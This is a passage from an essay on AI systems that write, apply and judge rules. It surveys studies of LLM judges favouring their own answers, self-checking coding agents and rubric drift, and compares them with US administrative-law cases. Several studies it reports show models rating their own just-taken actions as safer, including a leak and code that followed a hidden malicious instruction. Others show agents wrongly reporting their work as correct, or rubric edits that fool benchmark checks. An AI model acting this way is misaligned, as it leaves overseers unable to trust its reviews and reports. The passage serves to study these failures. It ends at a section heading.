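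On IFEval, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy as a judge rose from 84% at its default setting to 92% when the researchers set its reasoning effort explicitly, but its ratio also rose, from 0.98 to about 1.6. The margins of error are wide, so the safest conclusion is that more reasoning makes a judge more accurate but not more neutral.

### Related judges and panels

Having another model from the same family do the judging is not much of a safeguard. Pombal and colleagues calculated the same ratio for other models in the judge's family. On the programming tests, it was 11.91 for GPT-5 and 8.95 for GPT-oss-120B. GPT-oss-120B was more lenient towards its family than towards itself. For the other ten judges, the family ratio ranged from 0.94 to 1.70.

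Bias was lower when the researchers used the majority vote of five judges, one from each model family. The ratio fell from 20.15 to 4.18 for GPT-5's programs and from 1.78 to 1.29 for Claude Sonnet 4.5's. It fell significantly for four of the five panel members on the programming tests, but for none on IFEval, where there was less bias to remove. Even with four judges from other families voting, GPT-5's failures were still about four times as likely to pass as those of unrelated models, partly because the judges made some of the same mistakes.

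### Suspected causes

A judge might favour its own work because it recognises that work. Pombal and colleagues asked nine of the judges, leaving out GPT-5 and the Claude models, whether they had written each answer. On the programming tests, the ratio was 1.88 for the judges' own programs that they recognised and 0.72 for those they didn't. The gap was smaller on HealthBench (1.01 against 0.78) and too small to be conclusive on IFEval. Recognition is therefore a plausible cause, but the programs a model recognises may also differ in other ways from those it doesn't.

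Familiarity is a simpler explanation. A judge may prefer any text it finds predictable, meaning text to which it assigns a high probability, and its own text usually fits that description. If this were the whole cause, the bias should disappear when the judge compares equally predictable answers. Among the most predictable quarter of answers, the ratio was still 1.48 for programming, but only 1.03 on HealthBench and 0.94 on IFEval. Too few of the judges' own answers fell into the other quarters for a useful comparison. Familiarity can't account for all of the bias in programming, though it might account for much of it elsewhere.

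Length also matters, at least for programs. The ratio was 0.90 for the shortest quarter of the judges' own programs and 5.32 for the longest quarter. Long programs are harder to check, which leaves a judge more room to be lenient with its own work.

### Favouritism or a blind spot

A model can mark its own wrong answer as correct without being biased toward its own work. If it has learned that 7 × 8 is 54, it will answer 54 and then mark 54 as correct, no matter who wrote it.

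Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tried to separate favouritism from a simple inability to judge the question. They repeated four earlier studies, mostly with older models such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, in which a judge chose between its own inferior answer and a better one from another model. They then replaced the judge's answer with a third model's inferior answer to the same question. If the judge chooses the substitute just as often, its errors come from judging the question poorly rather than from favouring its own work.

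On a multiple-choice knowledge test, Llama 3.1 8B voted for its own wrong answers 35.5% of the time, only 0.3 percentage points more than for other models' wrong answers. Qwen 2.5 72B voted for its own 62% of the time, 19.3 points more than for other models'. On average, this comparison accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured. The rest was concentrated in certain models and tasks, and larger models often showed more of it.

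This objection is serious for the earlier studies but weakens Pombal and colleagues' results less, because their ratio already compares a judge's own failures with other models' failures. The comparison on tests that both GPT-5 and a rival had failed is even closer to Roytburg and colleagues' method. But it can't rule out a blind spot, because two programs can fail the same test for different reasons, and GPT-5 may miss only the kinds of mistakes it makes itself.

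Favouritism and blind spots do the same harm to someone who relies on the model's verdict, but they need different remedies. Hiding the author's name may prevent favouritism, while a blind spot requires a judge with different knowledge.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested for self-preference with writing style removed. Ten models each picked 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, then all ten scored the selections on a seven-point scale without knowing who had made them. Seven gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 had the biggest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated its selections among the best. No overall self-preference remained after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave almost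 everything similar scores.

The researchers then added labels, some of them false. A selection scored about 0.4 points higher when labeled "your own" than when credited to another language model, regardless of which label was true. All ten judges showed this effect.

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found almost the opposite about labels when models reviewed code and computer actions. Telling a model that it had written something had little effect, but models rated an action as safer and more correct when they had just taken it in the same conversation than when they saw it in a new one. In one setting, this made a model five times more likely to approve code that followed a malicious instruction hidden in its source material. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 right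 after leaking it.

The disagreement may come from the difference in tasks. A model judging story elements has little information besides the label, while a model judging code can examine the code itself. The conversation effect is more worrying for a rule-enforcing AI, because a company can easily remove a label but may well ask an AI to check its own work as it goes along. Khullar and colleagues also point out that developers often test such monitors on prepared examples. The bias is weaker there, so the tests make the monitors look more reliable than they will be in use.

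Other recent work is divided, partly because researchers measure different things. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found that models shared a preference for model-written text, but found no detectable preference for their own text over other models' text. It also cites a test of 20 judges on pairs of equally good answers, in which eight favoured their own answers and nine disfavoured them. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, by contrast, every judge ranked its own medical answers higher than the other judges did, by 0.32 to 2.94 places. Qwen 3.5 122B was among the models that inflated their own scores the most, but because its answers were weak, it still ranked itself above only 30.2% of its competitors. A company that looked only at how often a judge picked itself as the winner would have missed that bias.

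Better procedures can reduce the problem. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) reports that having judges assess several aspects of an answer separately cut self-preference by 31.5% on average, which leaves more than two thirds of it.

### The missing experiment

In all of these studies, the judge applied someone else's standards, such as the tests programmers wrote for LiveCodeBench or the criteria physicians wrote for HealthBench. An AI that enforces its own rule might be more biased than these judges, because it could write the rule to suit what it does well and then interpret it generously. Or it might be less biased, if writing the rule made the AI follow it more carefully. No published experiment seems to have had one model write a general rule, act under it and judge the result, with a comparison that would reveal leniency.

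In the nearest study, *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote texts for a translation test, took all three tests and marked all the translations. On average, every model came first on its own test. Claude placed 0.55 ranks higher on its own test than on the other two when the model that wrote each test also marked it, but only 0.09 ranks higher when an independent program did the marking. The figures were 0.26 and 0.12 for Gemini, and 0.29 and 0.24 for GPT-4.1. Writing the test and marking it therefore each seemed to help, and the two advantages added up.

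The models seem to have gained the first advantage without trying. In languages they knew poorly, such as Bemba and Aymara, they wrote repetitive phrases that they could translate better than their rivals. When they had to write a translation along with each text, they also seemed to avoid texts they couldn't translate well. With chat prompts in English, the advantage almost vanished for two of the three models. *Silencer* (2025) also found that models scored higher than they should have on mathematics and language tests they had written. But the models were writing test questions rather than rules, and the researchers decided what counted as a good translation.

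Other experiments, for different reasons, also do not test whether a model is lenient when it judges its own work by rules it wrote. Yu and colleagues had one model write a rubric and answer under it, but a separate model checked the answers. In *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), a judge wrote its own criteria but applied them to other models' answers. *Law in Silico* (2025) simulated a society in which language models made laws, judged cases and set penalties, but it was not intended to test whether a lawmaker went easy on itself.

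Programming agents already do something close to all three jobs. In the usual workflow, according to *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), one agent writes the code and the tests, chooses the expected results, interprets any failures and reports that the work is ready. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied ten agents that checked their own work, often with tests they had written. The agents caught only 61% of their wrong solutions. When an agent's checks found nothing wrong, the solution was correct just 52% of the time. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined 249 failed programs and found that in 71 of them (28.5%), the agent had built the same untested assumption or error into both the program and its check. Neither study asked the agents to check anyone else's work, so the high failure rates may just mean that the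 agents are poor at checking, not that they are lenient toward their own work.

An experiment that filled the gap could work like this:

1. Model A, model B and a person each write a rule for replying to complaints, from the same brief.
2. Both models reply to the same complaints under each of the three rules.
3. Both models judge all the replies under each rule, without being told who wrote them.
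4. People who don't know which model wrote a reply decide whether it really broke the rule.

The researchers would then compare model A's ratio under its own rule with its ratio under the other two rules. The table gives invented results.

| Rule and outcome | Own failures passed | Other model's failures passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone else's rule | 4.5% | 3% | 1.5 |
| Own rule, if authorship increases self-preference | 9% | 4% | 2.25 |
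| Own rule, if authorship makes the judge lenient to everyone | 6% | 4% | 1.5 |

The rule written by a person is a useful check on the rules the models draft. *RUBAS* (2026) found that rubrics were generally stricter after a person revised them than when models wrote them alone. A model could also write a rule so loose that no reply would break it, leaving no failures to count. The researchers should therefore also score all the replies against an outside standard.

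Vague rules need a different test, because people would disagree about which replies broke them. The researchers could show a judge the same 66-hour delay twice, once in its own record and once in a seller's, and see whether the verdict changed. They should also repeat the experiment with the judge ruling in the same conversation where it wrote the reply, since Khullar and colleagues found the strongest bias there.

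By a standard calculation, the experiment would need about 2,500 failed replies from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 4.5% and 3%, and more than that to show that authorship had changed the ratio.

### Judging outsiders

These ratios don't directly apply when the marketplace's AI decides whether a seller replied in time, because the AI isn't judging its own reply. But it has a rule and earlier rulings to defend. Suppose it has suspended 100 sellers on the view that an automatic acknowledgement is not an answer. If the next seller persuades it that an acknowledgement is an answer, some of those suspensions were wrong.

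Nobody seems to have tested whether models defend their rulings in this way. Khullar and colleagues' results give some reason to expect it, because a ruling is also the model's own work. If a seller appeals in the same conversation where the AI made its decision, the AI may review that decision less critically than a fresh copy would.

An AI that checks its own work tends to miss failures, while an AI that enforces its own rule may punish people who complied. *VerifierBench* (2026) studied agents that wrote programs to check other solutions, and examined 16 of these checkers that imposed requirements the task didn't justify. In eight cases, the agent had tested its checker only on solutions that already met the unjustified requirement, so the tests could not expose it. The marketplace's AI could make the same mistake if it counted only replies sent through the marketplace's message system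 and tested its rule only on such replies. The rule would seem to work, but a seller who had answered promptly by email would be suspended.

In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), a language model scored teaching assistants' feedback on students' work lower than human raters did, and scored model-written feedback higher. If the marketplace's AI had the same tendency when it scored the quality of replies, sellers whose staff wrote their own could also do worse than sellers who used a chatbot. Using a judge from a rival developer might not help, since that model could favor model-written text too.

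## Changes of meaning without a change of text

An AI judge could treat its own replies and everyone else's alike and still be unfair if its reading of the rule changed over time. Suppose it excuses one seller's 66-hour delay in January and suspends another seller for the same delay in June. Either reading of "a reasonable time" may be defensible, but nobody announced the change, so the second seller had no chance to adapt.

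### How an interpretation can move

A model doesn't normally retain earlier cases, so a company that wants consistent rulings may store them and show the model the most similar ones. This can gradually change the rule. Suppose the AI suspends any seller whose delay is at least 90% as long as the shortest delay it has already punished. It first suspends a seller for a 66-hour delay. A 60-hour delay is then long enough for suspension, followed by delays of 54, 49 and 45 hours. The limit has fallen by almost a third, although each ruling was close to the one before. Courts that follow precedent run a similar risk, but they publish their reasons, and the losing side can argue that a line of cases has gone too far.

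A new model version may also apply the same rules differently as soon as the company installs it. In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) gave several judge models the same rubric for choosing the less harmful of two answers. On one dataset, Qwen3-14B agreed with human choices on 82.6% of the pairs and DeepSeek-V3 on 73.1%, so the two models must have disagreed with each other on at least 9.5%. These models come from rival developers, and two versions of one model would probably differ less.

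A change in how a rule is read can be an improvement. In *EvoLM*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2026) had several judges apply rubrics from the same rubric writer. On a test of recognising the better answer, a small Qwen judge scored 46.0% and a larger one scored 62.4%.

The company may also edit the working rubric that the AI applies, for example to give more weight to complete replies, while the public policy stays the same. If the model is still in training, the training process may itself rewrite the criteria. These changes can build on each other, for instance when a new model's first rulings become the examples for its later ones.

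### When an agency changes its interpretation

A US agency may change its interpretation of a regulation without notice and comment. The Supreme Court confirmed this in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Assn* (2015), a dispute over whether employers owed overtime pay to mortgage-loan officers. The Department of Labor had written in 1999 and 2001 that they did. It issued new overtime regulations in 2004, and in 2006 it sent the Mortgage Bankers Association, a trade group, a letter saying the officers were exempt. In 2010 it withdrew the letter and returned to its earlier view, although the text of the regulations had not changed since 2006.

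The association sued, and a federal appeals court agreed with it. Constitutional Law Reporter (2015) quotes the court's view that an agency that significantly revises a definitive interpretation "has in effect amended its rule", which requires notice and comment. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision, according to SCOTUSblog's *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association*. It reasoned, as *Administrative Law Leading Case* summarises, that because an agency doesn't need notice and comment to issue an interpretation, it doesn't need them to amend or repeal one. It also reasoned that courts can't demand more procedure than the Administrative Procedure Act does, because the Act was a political compromise that only Congress may change. SCOTUSblog's *The Court slays the D.C. Circuit’s Paralyzed Veterans doctrine* points out that nearly all administrative-law scholars had already thought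 the appeals court's doctrine legally flawed.

This freedom also has practical reasons behind it. An agency's first interpretation may be wrong, and if changing it required notice and comment, which can take two years, the agency would have to keep applying a reading it no longer believed. If interpretations were hard to withdraw, agencies might also publish fewer of them, and people would know less about what to expect.

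The law also limits what an agency gains by changing its interpretation of a rule. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote for the Court that interpretative rules are convenient but lack the force of law (quoted in Courthouse News). Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Says DOL May Change Regulatory Interpretations without Undertaking Rulemaking* notes that an interpretation that conflicts with an earlier one gets "considerably less deference" from courts. Congress can also protect people who relied on the earlier interpretation, as the U.S. Supreme Court pointed out, and has done so in labour law.

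The complaint is that people rely on the old interpretation. An employer who stopped paying overtime in 2007 because of the Department's letter had to reconsider three years later, without having had a chance to comment. In a brief for several business groups, described in its *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association*, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued that fairness and predictability require notice and comment before an agency reverses a definitive interpretation that people rely on. National Law Review's lesson for employers was that the case would probably have ended differently if the 2006 interpretation had been part of the 2004 regulation. The complaint is stronger when courts defer to the new interpretation, because it then affects people almost as a new regulation would. Justices Scalia and Thomas agreed with the result in *Perez* but wrote separately to criticise that deference.

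The marketplace can reinterpret its rules as freely as the Department of Labor can, with few of the same limits. It also has less need to, since a private company can amend its policy in an afternoon. As with the restroom letter, everyone could see what the Department had decided and when, so opponents had a document to challenge. An AI that simply starts deciding cases differently may not produce such a document.

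### Edits that pass the usual checks

Developers often refine a rubric by rewording it and checking that the judge still agrees with human choices on a benchmark, a standard set of test cases. They then use the rubric on other material, where they may have no human choices. Ding and colleagues tested whether a rubric could pass the benchmark check and still lead the judge to make wrong choices on the other material, which they call the target.

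Let A(R, D) be the share of comparisons in dataset D on which a judge using rubric R agrees with people. In their definition, an edit that turns R into R′ causes drift if two conditions hold:

- A(R′, target) < A(R, target) − τ, so agreement on the target falls by more than a margin τ.
- A(R′, benchmark) ≥ A(R, benchmark) − ε, so agreement on the benchmark falls by no more than a small tolerance ε.

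The researchers used five collections of human preferences to build four pairs of benchmark and target, two about helpfulness and two about harmlessness. The judge (Qwen3-14B) and the answers stayed the same, and only the rubric's wording could change. An automated search had another model reword the rubric many times, discarded versions that did worse on a sample of the benchmark, and chose the remaining version that most reduced the judge's agreement with people on a sample of the target. For comparison, the researchers also refined the rubric for the benchmark alone, as a well-meaning developer might. The table shows the judge's agreement with people on cases the search had not used.

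| Benchmark–target pair | Benchmark, original rubric | Benchmark, after search | Target, original rubric | Target, refined for benchmark alone | Target, after search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra-Real (helpfulness) | 72.8% | 73.2% | 61.9% | 60.4% | 52.4% |
| Ultra-Creative (helpfulness) | 72.8% | 72.1% | 59.1% | 58.2% | 54.5% |
| SafeRLHF-RMB (harmlessness) | 68.6% | 70.6% | 82.6% | 85.0% | 54.7% |
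| Anthropic-SafeRLHF (harmlessness) | 67.4% | 69.1% | 69.8% | 65.1% | 62.7% |

Agreement fell most on SafeRLHF-RMB, by 27.9 points, almost to the 50% expected from guessing. The benchmark score improved, so a developer looking only at the benchmark would have missed the fall. The largest fall for helpfulness was 9.5 points. Refining for the benchmark alone did much less damage and helped in one case, but on Anthropic-SafeRLHF it still lowered agreement on the target by 4.7 points.

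The edited rubrics would probably not have made a reader suspicious. In blind comparisons, two language models consistently preferred them to the originals, and human evaluators tended to as well. The edits changed how much weight the rubrics gave to different sensible considerations. One helpfulness rubric came to favour short answers so strongly that the judge using it chose a minimal answer over a more informative one. A harmlessness rubric treated not engaging as the safest choice, even for innocent questions.

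Changing the judge didn't solve the problem. On SafeRLHF-RMB, the edited rubric reduced agreement from 82.2% to 60.5% for Gemma-3-27B and from 73.1% to 54.3% for DeepSeek-V3, although the search had used neither of them as a judge. Ding and colleagues also tried three common precautions:

| Precaution | Remaining loss, Ultra-Real | Remaining loss, SafeRLHF-RMB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 points | 27.9 points |
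| Showing the judge a few correct examples | 9.0 | 25.3 |
| Majority vote of three judges | 5.8 | 25.7 |
| Requiring the rubric to pass a second benchmark | 4.3 | 27.9 |

If two or four good examples barely correct a judge model, a few bad rulings reused as examples may not mislead it much either. But a company that stores its rulings could show the model far more than four.

The changed preferences carried over into models trained on the judge's choices. A third-party judge preferred a model trained with the edited rubric to one trained with the original in only 40.2% of comparisons on Ultra-Real's target and 41.7% on Anthropic-SafeRLHF's. More surprisingly, the edited rubric also produced worse models when both training and testing used benchmark material, where the rubric had passed its check; the judge preferred them in 43.1% and 33.7% of comparisons. Two rubrics can have the same overall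 accuracy and still make different mistakes, and training can amplify those differences.

The search looked for harmful edits and had samples from the target to guide it, so the largest losses show what is possible, not what usually happens. The benchmark-only results better indicate what to expect from an AI that edits its own rubric without seeking harmful edits.

### Criteria that change during training

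Training gives developers a good reason to change the criteria. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) explains why with a short calculation. Suppose a model sometimes gives answer A, which scores 0.9, and sometimes answer B, which scores 0.4. Moving 10 percentage points of probability from B to A raises the average score by 0.1 × (0.9 − 0.4) = 0.05. If both answers score 0.9, the move gains nothing, so training does not favor either. As a model improves, more of its answers meet every criterion and the differences in score disappear. *RARE* (2026) tracked this while training models to write video scripts, and found that all eight attempts got full marks on a growing number of the starting criteria.

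If every seller replies within 48 hours, a rule requiring this has succeeded, but a training process would treat the criterion as useless and replace it with a harder one, perhaps 24 hours and then 12. A seller who always takes 30 hours would pass at first and later fail for the same behavior. Replacing criteria that everyone meets is therefore sensible in training but risky in a system that also enforces rules on people. Shan and Shao list "criterion drift" among the risks of methods that update rubrics and models together.

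*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) warns that a uniform schedule can change criteria too early, too late or unnecessarily, and proposes updating them only when the rewards show a need. Methods also differ in what they hold fixed while the criteria change, and this difference is more important than timing.

In RLCER, the correct answers stay fixed, and a criterion counts only if meeting it has a correlation above 0.2 with getting the right answer. In *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics*, the average correlation rose during training, and the reward for reasoning became harder for the model to earn. When the researchers stopped rewarding better criteria, the correlation stayed flat and the reward became easier to earn. The full method also had a steadier learning curve. With the larger of two models, it scored 37.5% on a 2024 mathematics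 contest, compared with 34.8% for training on answers alone, but it did slightly worse on a set of medical questions.

*ARCO* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also relies on known answers, but uses one rubric model to both write and score the criteria. An agent answers questions by searching for information in several steps. For each step, the rubric model writes three criteria and scores the step on them. It learns to make the step scores add up to 1 when the final answer is right and 0 when it is wrong. The model could do this by writing meaningless words that happened to produce scores with the right total, so a penalty keeps its wording close to the original.

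That penalty discourages changes to the rubrics' wording but not to how the model applies them. The scoring part of the model keeps learning, so the same criterion could earn a different score later in training. This is useful if the scores become more accurate, and ARCO had the highest share of exact answers in all six combinations of dataset and model that Tian and colleagues tested. In one, it scored 42.8%, compared with 41.0% for the best rival. But an outsider who compared early and late rubrics could find nearly identical text and miss the change in scoring. The rubrics were also only a partial guide to what the model was scoring. Given a rubric and four possible steps, another model identified the right step 42% to 55% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Tian and colleagues leave schedules that respond to drift to future work.

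DynamicRubric works on open-ended questions, which have no answer key. Its rubric writer takes a set of answers and writes yes-or-no criteria that separate them. If a share p of the answers meets a criterion, the writer's reward for it is p(1 − p), which is highest at 0.25 when half the answers meet it and falls to zero when all or none do. This reward doesn't depend on whether the criterion favors good or bad answers. "Names the order" and "fails to name the order" earn the same reward but would push training in opposite directions. The method therefore also rewards rubrics that reproduce the known ranking of a separate set of answers.

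Removing those ranked answers lowered the rubric writer's average accuracy only from 58.1% to 56.9%, so the reversal that is mathematically possible did not happen on a large scale in that test. Models trained with the full method won 67.1% of comparisons on one writing benchmark, compared with 58.5% for models trained with fixed rubrics from a much larger model. An updated rubric writer also produced bigger gains than an outdated one on all four writing benchmarks. The researchers report that a model trained this way now handles all requests for AI answers in WeChat Search, tens of millions a day, and that it increased searches and the time users spent. They did not publish the size of these increases. The company refreshes the ranked answers in that system as its objectives change, so whoever ranks them can also change the standard.

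EvoLM has the weakest fixed point. One model writes both the rubrics and the answers, and the main method trains the rubric writer on pairs that count the model's current answer as better than one from 20 to 100 training steps earlier. If training improves the answers, these pairs are an easy source of information. If it makes the answers longer and emptier, the rubric writer learns to reward that too, and the next round of training pushes the answers further in the same direction.

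Li and colleagues' results show no general collapse of this kind. Their model averaged 69.3% on twelve benchmarks, compared with 68.3% when the rubric writer was trained first and then kept fixed. The rubrics also became less vague. Criteria that were mere labels fell from 21.9% to 0.3% of the total, while criteria that named a specific expected value rose from 6.9% to 19.3%. In one mathematics problem, for example, the rubric put most of its weight on the answer being 144. However, most of the twelve benchmarks have checkable answers. On the open-ended writing benchmark, where a gradual change of taste would be hardest to notice, the model scored 42.2%, below the 45.9% it scored with rubrics from an untrained version of itself.

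Most of the results for these four methods concern the quality of answers or the accuracy of rubrics. They don't show whether an answer that passed at the start of training would still pass at the end, which is what a seller would want to know about a rule.

### Ten small updates

A company can test this by keeping a set of decided cases and having the AI decide them again after every update. Suppose the marketplace keeps 200 cases and sets an alarm to go off when more than ten verdicts (5%) change. It then makes ten updates, each of which reverses 2% of the verdicts not yet reversed. After k updates, 200 × (1 − 0.98ᵏ) verdicts have changed.

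| Update | Verdicts reversed by this update | Verdicts that differ from the original | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.0% |
| 2 | 3.9 | 7.9 | 4.0% |
| 3 | 3.8 | 11.8 | 5.9% |
| 5 | 3.7 | 19.2 | 9.6% |
| 10 | 3.3 | 36.6 | 18.3% |

The alarm never sounds if the company compares each round with the previous one, because no update changes more than 2% of the verdicts. Yet by the end, about 37 verdicts have changed, almost one in five. Comparing each round with the original verdicts sets off the alarm at the third update.

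Some changes may be noise, since a model can give different verdicts on the same case even without an update. If two runs of the unchanged judge typically differ on 3% of cases, the difference from the original verdicts will start at about 3% and stay there, whereas drift will make it grow. The direction of the changes also matters. If 35 of the 37 reversals go against sellers, the AI has become stricter, but if they split evenly, it may just have become less consistent.

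The alarm detects drift only in the kinds of case it covers. If all 200 cases are about late parcels, the AI's treatment of refund disputes could change completely without setting off the alarm, much as the edited rubrics passed their benchmark. The company would need to add new kinds of case as they arise and have people decide some of them independently.

### Telling drift from learning

A changed verdict may correct a mistake. The AI also produced the original 200 verdicts, and some of them were probably wrong, so a company that kept them all would keep the errors too. Legitimate learning differs from drift in that an announced interpretation explains the changes and applies equally to similar cases.

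An outsider can test such an explanation by using it to predict which verdicts should change. Suppose the marketplace announces that from 1 March an automatic acknowledgement no longer counts as an answer. In 25 of the 200 cases, the AI had cleared a seller only because of an automatic acknowledgement, so only those 25 verdicts should change. The outsider finds that 20 of the 37 reversals are among those 25. The other 17 have nothing to do with acknowledgements, and five verdicts that should have changed did not. The announcement explains most of the reversals, but 22 of the 200 verdicts don't fit it. This test can expose a bad explanation, even a convincing one, but it doesn't establish whether the explanation gives the AI's real reason.

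To run the test, the outsider would need a record of:

- every version of the public policy, the working rubric and any instructions about how to read them, with dates;
- the facts of each case as the AI received them, the verdict, and any earlier rulings it saw as examples;
- the model version and settings behind each verdict;
- a dated note of each intended change of interpretation, with the reason and the name of the person who approved it;
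- the verdicts on the fixed set of cases after every update.

With these, the outsider could also find the cause of a change by altering one thing at a time. If the old model reverses 30 of the 37 verdicts when it uses the new rubric, the rubric probably caused most of the change. If it reverses only three, the new model or the stored examples are more likely causes. This test requires access to the old model, which a marketplace that rents its AI from a developer may lose when the developer retires that version. The saved verdicts would then be the main evidence of how the AI used to read the rule.

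## Outside review of what a rule means

With good records, an outsider can show that the marketplace's AI changed its reading of "a reasonable time", but this helps the suspended seller only if someone other than the AI has the power to reject the new reading. Courts have that power over US agencies, but judges have long disagreed about how much weight an agency's view of its own regulation deserves. Both sides argued their case in *Kisor v. Wilkie*, the 2019 decision in which the US Supreme Court kept Auer deference but narrowed it.

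### The veteran's service records

James Kisor served in Vietnam and applied for disability benefits in 1982, saying he had post-traumatic stress disorder. The Department of Veterans Affairs refused because its psychiatrist concluded that he didn't have the disorder. In 2006 Kisor asked the Department to reopen the claim. It accepted a new diagnosis and granted benefits, but only from 2006. One of its regulations allowed it to backdate benefits if it had overlooked "relevant" service records in its original decision. Kisor had found two such records, and both confirmed he had taken part in a military operation.

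An appeals board inside the Department decided that the records weren't relevant, because the Department had based its original refusal on the diagnosis and nobody disputed that Kisor saw combat. Kisor replied that a record is relevant if it bears on any requirement for benefits. A federal appeals court thought both readings were reasonable and deferred to the board. The Department had written the word "relevant", decided what it meant, and relied on that meaning to refuse more than twenty years of benefits.

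All nine justices agreed to set the appeals court's decision aside, though only five wanted to keep Auer deference. Writing for those five, Kagan set conditions that an agency's reading must meet before a court defers to it. *What Kisor Means for the Future of Auer Deference*, published by the Yale Journal on Regulation, counts five steps:

1. **The regulation is genuinely ambiguous.** The judge must first try to work out its meaning from its text, structure, history and purpose, as if there were no agency to ask.
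2. **The agency's reading is reasonable.** It has to fall within the range of meanings that the judge's own analysis left open.
3. **The reading is the agency's official position.** A staff memorandum in the Federal Register can qualify, but a speech by a mid-level official can't.
4. **The question calls on the agency's expertise.** An agency has no special insight into a simple term of property law, for example.
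5. **The reading reflects fair and considered judgement.** Courts should not defer to a "convenient litigating position", or to a new reading that would cause "unfair surprise" to people who relied on an old one.

A judge can still adopt a reading that fails one of these conditions, but only if they find it persuasive on its merits, as with anyone else's argument.

The appeals court had erred by calling the regulation ambiguous without first making a serious effort to interpret it. Kagan also questioned whether the board's ruling was the Department's official position. The government's own lawyer had pointed out that the board's 100 or so members individually decide about 80,000 cases a year, and that none of their decisions sets a precedent. When the case went back in 2020, the appeals court found that the regulation had only one reasonable meaning, which was the board's. Kisor still did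 not get the money, although this time the judges had interpreted the regulation themselves.

### Why a court might trust the author

Kagan's reasons for keeping deference had only four votes. Chief Justice John Roberts, the fifth member of the majority, joined her on the conditions for deference and on respect for precedent, but did not join her argument that the doctrine was right in the first place.

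When Congress lets an agency write regulations, it knows that some will be ambiguous, but it almost never specifies who should resolve the ambiguity. Kagan based her argument on the presumption that Congress would usually choose the agency, unless there was evidence to the contrary.

One reason is that the author may know what the rule was supposed to mean. People who receive an unclear email usually ask the sender. Kagan accepted that this reason is weak if the drafters never thought about the problem, and weaker still if many years have passed and the agency has changed its mind.

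She gave more weight to policy. Whether a jar of pâté counts as a gel at airport security depends on what makes gels dangerous and whether a hijacker could use the jar the same way. An agency can investigate this and consult the people affected. Unlike federal judges, it also answers to the president, who answers to voters.

Deference can also make the law more uniform. Police captains paid on a "salary basis" could not get overtime, but pay that was "subject to" deductions might not qualify as a salary. Before *Auer*, four federal appeals courts had held that captains' pay was subject to deductions if a manual allowed them, while two had required a realistic chance of a deduction. If the Department of Labor had published its reading earlier and the courts had deferred to it, captains across the country would have had the same rights.

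### The case for independent judgement

Justice Neil Gorsuch would have abolished the doctrine. In a separate opinion in the same U.S. Supreme Court case, joined in full by Justice Clarence Thomas and in part by two other justices, he began with the Administrative Procedure Act's requirement that courts "determine the meaning" of an agency's action. He argued that a judge who adopts a reading other than the best one hasn't determined the meaning. Similarly, he wrote, if a law required a judge to determine a criminal's sentence, the judge would not be obeying it by imposing a longer sentence than seemed right only because the prosecutor's request was reasonable.

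Kagan replied that the Act doesn't specify how a court should determine the meaning, so checking whether the agency's reading is reasonable is one way to do it. Gorsuch objected that if the Act allows any method, a court could also "determine" the meaning by always agreeing with the agency.

They also disagreed about notice and comment. Gorsuch considered deference a shortcut around it, because an agency can announce a reading in a press release and a court may then have to accept it. Kagan answered that the agency can punish people only for breaking the regulation itself, which did go through notice and comment, and that the court makes the final decision on whether to accept the reading. Kagan is formally correct, but Gorsuch's description seems closer to the practical effect on someone who loses because of the new reading.

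Gorsuch had a good reply to the comparison with email. Courts defer to the agency's current view, which may differ from the drafters' because staff leave and presidents change. He compared this to asking a computer's latest user what someone else meant by an email sent from it years earlier.

Kagan rejected the claim that deference encourages agencies to write vague rules, because there was scarcely an anecdote to support it and agencies have strong reasons to write clearly. Gorsuch responded that if an unclear rule gives its author more power, people lose an independent decision about its meaning, whether or not the author was vague on purpose. Without deference, an agency that lost in court might have to amend the rule openly, and the public could comment on the new wording.

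This argument of Gorsuch's is probably the most useful one in the case for thinking about AI, because it applies to a careless author as much as to a scheming one. An argument that depended on motive would be weak, since the evidence so far suggests that models write loose rules mostly out of carelessness, and there is no good evidence that they do so to gain discretion.

Gorsuch still wanted judges to consider an agency's view. Under *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), a judge gives that view weight according to its thoroughness, its reasoning and its consistency over time. He and Kagan mainly disagreed about how often the law fails to settle a question. Kagan thought the usual tools of interpretation sometimes leave no single right answer, so someone has to make a policy choice, while Gorsuch thought judges can nearly always find a best reading, as they do with contracts and statutes.

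To take invented numbers, suppose people challenge 100 agency readings, and a judge would consider 60 of them the best reading, 30 reasonable but not the best, and 10 unreasonable.

| Approach | Readings upheld | Challengers who lose although the judge prefers their reading |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's own view | 60 | 0 |
| Deference to every reasonable reading | 90 | 30 |
| Deference under *Kisor*, if 6 of the 30 meet every condition | 66 | 6 |

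Roberts wrote that the two sides were closer than they seemed, because the cases that meet Kagan's conditions largely overlap with those in which an agency ought to persuade a judge anyway. In the example, he would expect few cases like the six. Gorsuch agreed that the doctrine was now a "paper tiger", but objected that it still denied some people an independent decision and gave lower courts a complicated test.

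Precedent was the deciding reason to keep the doctrine. Courts had applied it thousands of times, and Kagan warned that overruling it would let people reopen many settled readings. Congress could also have abolished it at any time but had not.

### Whether Auer deference survives *Loper Bright*

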